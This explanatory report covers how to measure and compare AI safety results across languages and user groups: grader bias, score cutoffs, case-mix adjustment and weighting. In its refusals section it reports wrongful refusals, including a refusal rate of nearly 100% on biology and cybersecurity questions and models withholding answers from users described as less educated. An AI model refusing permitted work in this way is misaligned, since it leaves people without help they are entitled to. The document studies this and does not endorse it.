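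| Source | Groups | Prompts | Statistic | Gap | Margin of error given with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vij and colleagues | 10 languages | Up to 699 per language, one run | Answers that people judged acceptable | All languages within about 10 to 15 points of English | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 languages | 315 per language, ten runs | Unsafe answers | Grok models: 22.0% in English, 12.3% in Bengali | No |
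| *AIR-BENCH Live* | English, and four languages pooled | 670 in English, 2,680 in all | Mean safety score, 0 to 1 | Up to 0.12 lower in the pooled set | No |
| *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* | 6 languages | 75 per language | Unsafe answers | 0 in English, 5 to 8 in each other language | No |
| Anthropic | 7 languages, pooled | Not stated with the rate | Harmless answers to harmful requests | Not reported by language | Yes, ±0.73 points |

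The largest gap between English and pooled scores in *AIR-BENCH Live* understates the drop from English to the other languages, because the pooled set includes English. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 over all four languages. English makes up a quarter of the prompts, so the other three languages must average 0.49, which is 0.16 below English rather than 0.12. That average could still hide a much lower score in one of the three. For eight of the 12 models without a perfect score, the pooled and English scores differ by 0.03 or less, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 670 prompts per language.

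*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* reports no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. The other languages used translations of the same prompts, so each unsafe answer in those languages can be paired with a safe English answer to the same prompt. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.063 for Tagalog, which has five such pairs, and 0.008 for each of Swahili and Bengali, which have eight. The highest rate, 24% for Yoruba on one type of prompt, is 6 answers out of 25, with an interval from 11% to 43%. A small model labelled those six answers, and no Yoruba speaker has checked them.

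An automatic grader can create a gap between languages by itself. Vij and colleagues found that their grader disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu answers, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. The Japanese disagreement rate is larger than the gap between any language and English. The researchers based their published rates on the human verdicts, but most evaluators can't afford human annotation.

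Models are not always safest in English, either. Vij and colleagues found that one of their two models did about 14 points worse on privacy in English than in its best other language, although English scores were slightly better overall. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites an earlier finding that languages with little training data elicited harmful content about three times as often as well-resourced ones. In contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of 61 model configurations gave the most unsafe answers in English. These include all 16 Grok and all four DeepSeek configurations, while GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Many of the 22 are the same model at different settings, so they amount to fewer than 22 independent results.

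Averaging over models causes the same problem as averaging over users. English was the least safe language when averaged over Zhang and colleagues' whole data set, mostly because of Grok, which supplied about a quarter of the configurations. A reader who saw only that average might wrongly conclude that GPT models are also least safe in English.

Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 94.67% of harmful requests sent through its developer interface without further instructions. This figure is an average over seven languages and 16 policy areas. If each language supplied a seventh of the prompts, the 5.33% failure rate could mean that the model failed about 5% of the time in every language, or 37% of the time in one and never in the others. Claude Opus 5 scored 1.67 points higher, and Anthropic attributes most of that difference to questions about illegal drugs. If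 the 16 policy areas had equal numbers of prompts, Fable 5.1 must have scored at least 13 points lower than Opus 5 in that area.

Anthropic's tables give no margin of error for scores of exactly 0% or 100%. They also omit the number of prompts, so a reader can't work out what failure rates a score with no failures rules out. Anthropic does publish capability by language, and its *Multilingual support* page puts the newer Claude Fable 5.2 at 99.2% of its English score in both Bengali and Swahili. But a model can understand a language well and still apply its safety rules less reliably in it.

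### Refusals and blocked requests

Wrongful refusals can also concentrate in a few kinds of use. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its safety classifiers passed some requests to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. But *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI saw a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the rate was about 35%.

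These figures are compatible. If 1% of sessions were about biology and the classifiers interrupted all of them, those sessions would add only one percentage point to an overall interruption rate below 5%. But the figures don't separate wrongful blocks from justified ones, so they don't give a false positive rate for any group. In its September card, Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but still trigger more often than Opus 5's.

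Refusals can also depend on who the user appears to be. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, in which researchers put a short user biography before each test question. The models withheld information more often and answered less accurately when the biography described someone with less education, weaker English or a home outside the US. All three models are several generations old, so the rates may have changed.

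### Counting failures or grading them

Evaluators often grade the harm in each answer on a scale and then call every answer at or above some cut "unsafe". Suppose an evaluator grades 1,000 answers in each of two languages from 0 (harmless) to 10 (very harmful), and all answers not listed below score 0:

| | Language P | Language Q |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that score 3 | 0 | 100 |
| Answers that score 4 | 40 | 0 |
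| Answers that score 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Unsafe if the cut is 3 | 4% | 11% |
| Unsafe if the cut is 4 | 4% | 1% |
| Unsafe if the cut is 8 | 0% | 1% |
| Mean harm score | 0.16 | 0.40 |

With a cutoff of 4, P fails four times as often as Q, but with a cutoff of 3 or 8, or by mean score, Q is worse. The mean also treats ten answers that score 1 as equal to one that scores 10, which few people would accept if a score of 10 means that someone could get killed.

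The choice of cutoff matters less when answers are clearly safe or clearly harmful. Zhang and colleagues graded answers from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (a safe refusal) and counted 4 and 5 as safe. Most scores were at the extremes, and an analysis that used the full scale gave the same rankings.

Other tests produce more borderline answers. Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately strict, and says that many of the drug-related answers it counted as failures discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. More lenient grading would probably shrink the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Borderline answers may also be more common in some languages. Vij and colleagues found that in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, models sometimes gave a warning and then partial instructions. Their automatic grader often accepted such answers, so it would overstate safety most in those languages.

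A yes-or-no count also cannot record answers that are neither safe nor harmful. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) criticises safety benchmarks for measuring safety only by whether the model refuses, and warns that garbled output in some languages distorts the results. A garbled answer gives no harmful help, but counting it as safe makes a model look safer in the languages it handles worst. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in the Grok models and found that only 2.2% of answers suggested the model had not understood.

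*IndicSafe* (2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages and sorted their 60,000 answers into four categories instead of two: safe (50.5%), unsafe (18.7%), refusal (18.4%) and ambiguous (12.4%). Counting the ambiguous answers as unsafe would raise the unsafe rate to 31.1%. The refusals need a separate judgement, because a refusal is correct only when the request is dangerous.

### When groups bring different requests

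Groups can also differ in case mix, the mixture of easy and difficult requests that they bring. Suppose a chatbot has the following record:

| | English | Another language |
|---|---|---|
| Routine requests | 4 unsafe answers in 400 (1%) | 18 in 900 (2%) |
| High-risk requests | 60 in 600 (10%) | 15 in 100 (15%) |
| All requests | 64 in 1,000 (6.4%) | 33 in 1,000 (3.3%) |

The other language has a higher failure rate for both types of request, but its overall rate is only about half as high, because its speakers mostly make routine requests. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It can also make a safe system look dangerous in one language only because the test prompts in that language are harder.

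Vij and colleagues faced the same difficulty because they had translated only 148 prompts into Cantonese, all about privacy or intellectual property. They did not test Cantonese on attempts to get round the safeguards, where the models were weakest in other languages, so comparing overall rates would favour Cantonese. They say that such partly translated languages may be missing from the headline figures.

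Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model usually performs differently across groups when their cases differ. For example, suppose a model correctly estimates each patient's risk of an illness, which is 5% for everyone in one group and 40% for everyone in another. The most accurate prediction for every patient is "no illness", which is right for 95% of the first group and 60% of the second. Nothing in the data would let the model do better, so the gap in accuracy doesn't show that anyone neglected the second group.

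They propose a weighted evaluation that compares a group's result with what the whole population's result would be if it had the group's case mix. The evaluator chooses a control variable *V*, such as the type of request, and weights each case by the share of cases with the same *V* that come from group *a*:

*M*ₐ = Σ *w*ᵢ*m*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = *P*(group *a* | *V*ᵢ)

*T*ₐ = group *a*'s own average − *M*ₐ

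Here *m*ᵢ is 1 if the answer in case *i* is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. For the other language in the table, a routine request gets a weight of 900/1,300, or 0.69, and a high-risk one 100/700, or 0.14. The weighted population rate is 2.6%. The language's own rate is 3.3%, so *T* is +0.7 points, and the language's unsafe rate is higher than its case mix explains. The population includes the language's own requests, which makes the gap smaller. The rate for English alone, at the same case mix, is 1.9%.

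Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on US census survey data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. People's recorded characteristics explained more of the differences between groups for a model predicting income than for one predicting enrolment in public health insurance. Adding race and ethnicity to the insurance model improved its predictions for nearly all the groups, so the other characteristics left out something relevant.

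Zhang and colleagues separate hard requests from hard languages with a method from educational testing. Their model estimates the log-odds that model *j* answers prompt *i* safely in language *L* as

*α*ᵢ[(*θ*ⱼ + *δ*ⱼ_L) − (*β*ᵢ + *γ*_L + *τ*ᵢ_L)]

The first bracket is the model's general safety *θ* plus an adjustment *δ* for the language. The second is the sum of the prompt's difficulty in English, the language's general difficulty and *τ*, the extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. *α* measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*, although some severe mistranslations made individual prompts look unusually hard. An evaluator whose prompts differ between languages could use such a model, as long as some prompts appear in every language.

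### When adjustment explains too much

However, adjustment can hide a real harm. Suppose a classifier labels 30% of harmless messages in one dialect "high-risk", but only 10% of other harmless messages. The chatbot refuses half of the messages with that label and 1% of the rest, so it refuses 15.7% of harmless messages in the dialect and 5.9% of the others. If the evaluator controls for the risk label, the gap disappears, because the chatbot refuses messages with the same label at the same rate. But all the messages were harmless, so the entire 9.8-point gap comes from wrongful refusals.

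Pfohl and colleagues recognise this limit, noting that an arbitrarily poor model can pass the weighted comparison if it never uses group membership and the control variable covers all its inputs. For example, a chatbot trained on too little text in one dialect could pass because it would answer everyone who wrote in that dialect equally badly.

A control variable that is too detailed has a similar effect. If it almost identifies the group, there is almost nobody outside the group to compare with, and adjustment seems to explain any difference. For example, the full text of a request reveals its language, so an evaluator who controlled for the text would find no gap between languages, even if the system worked much worse in some of them.

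Evaluators should therefore control for what the user asked, not for how the system classified or handled it. But the system's performance may also affect what users ask. If speakers of a language stop asking medical questions because the answers are poor, the remaining requests will be easier and the failure rate will fall. Pfohl and colleagues warn that when data miss part of the intended population in this way, neither raw nor adjusted comparisons are valid without assumptions about who is missing. They also assume that accurate prediction for each group serves fairness, though they say this should not be taken for granted.

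An evaluator who changes only the user, as in a name-swap audit, does not need to choose a control variable. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, made 190,911 variants of real writing requests at different levels of English fluency and gave them to 34 open-weight models. The least fluent versions received substantially worse answers, which reflected the vocabulary and organisation of the prompt but not its spelling mistakes. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, found that models applied different standards of medical care to people of different ethnicities with the same symptoms, and that factual answers leaned more conservative for older users and more liberal for younger ones.

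Such experiments miss failures on requests that only one group makes. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally, partly because an English name in a translated prompt can weaken the test. Adapted prompts are more realistic, but they no longer match across languages, so evaluators have to account for case mix again.

### Choosing the weights

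An average over groups needs weights, and the choice can decide which improvements look worthwhile. Suppose the system in the opening example serves ten languages, nine with a failure rate of 0.78% and one with 8%. The table shows the average now and after two possible improvements:

| Weights | Now | Rate halved in the worst language | Rate halved in the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test cases | 1.00% | 0.88% | 0.62% |
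| Equal weight for each language | 1.51% | 1.11% | 1.15% |
| Worst language only | 8% | 4% | 8% |

Weighting by share of users counts every user equally and shows how many failures to expect in total. It suits a developer who wants to know how much harm the system causes overall, but it rewards improving the largest groups first. Test sets also rarely match the population of users. If the worst language accounted for 20% of users instead of 3%, the overall failure rate would be 2.2%.

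The choice of prompts also determines how much each kind of harm counts in the average. In the full set used by Vij and colleagues, 251 of the 699 prompts covered attempts to get round the safeguards, and the other four categories had 100 to 148 each. If a model handled 50% of those 251 prompts acceptably and 90% of the others, it would average 76% over all prompts but 82% if each category had equal weight.

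Weighting each language equally keeps the results for a large language from hiding those for a small one, but the average then depends on how the evaluator defines the groups. *IndoSafety* (2025) tested models on several language varieties used in Indonesia. In one of the paper's test sets, Sailor2, a model built for Southeast Asia, gave unsafe answers to between 32% and 40% of the prompts. An evaluator who counted each variety as a separate language would give Indonesia several times the weight of a country with only one variety.

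Reporting only the worst group makes sense when a developer promises that a system is safe for everyone who uses it. This metric ignores improvements in all other groups, and the measured worst rate tends to be too high when there are many small groups. But a claim that a system meets a minimum standard in every language depends on the worst group, and neither average can support it.

### How often developers publish group results

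Outside evaluators can reweight an average only if the developer publishes results by group. Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers issued with model releases and found that 121 (65%) contained nothing on disparate performance, meaning unequal results across groups of people. They scored the detail of each report as 0 (nothing), 1 (a vague mention), 2 (concrete results) or 3 (results with enough method to understand them). The average score on disparate performance was 0.70 for companies and 1.62 for academic developers, though only eight of the releases were academic.

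These scores may overstate how much developers reveal about safety. The category includes general performance in different languages, so a report can score well without giving any failure rate on harmful requests or any rate of wrongful refusals. Reuel and colleagues scored whether developers reported results, not whether their methods were sound. They finished collecting reports in October 2025.

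One developer said in an interview that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Government institutes could supply some of the missing results, as they did with their test in ten languages. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no joint exercise that the institutes' network had published after July 2025.
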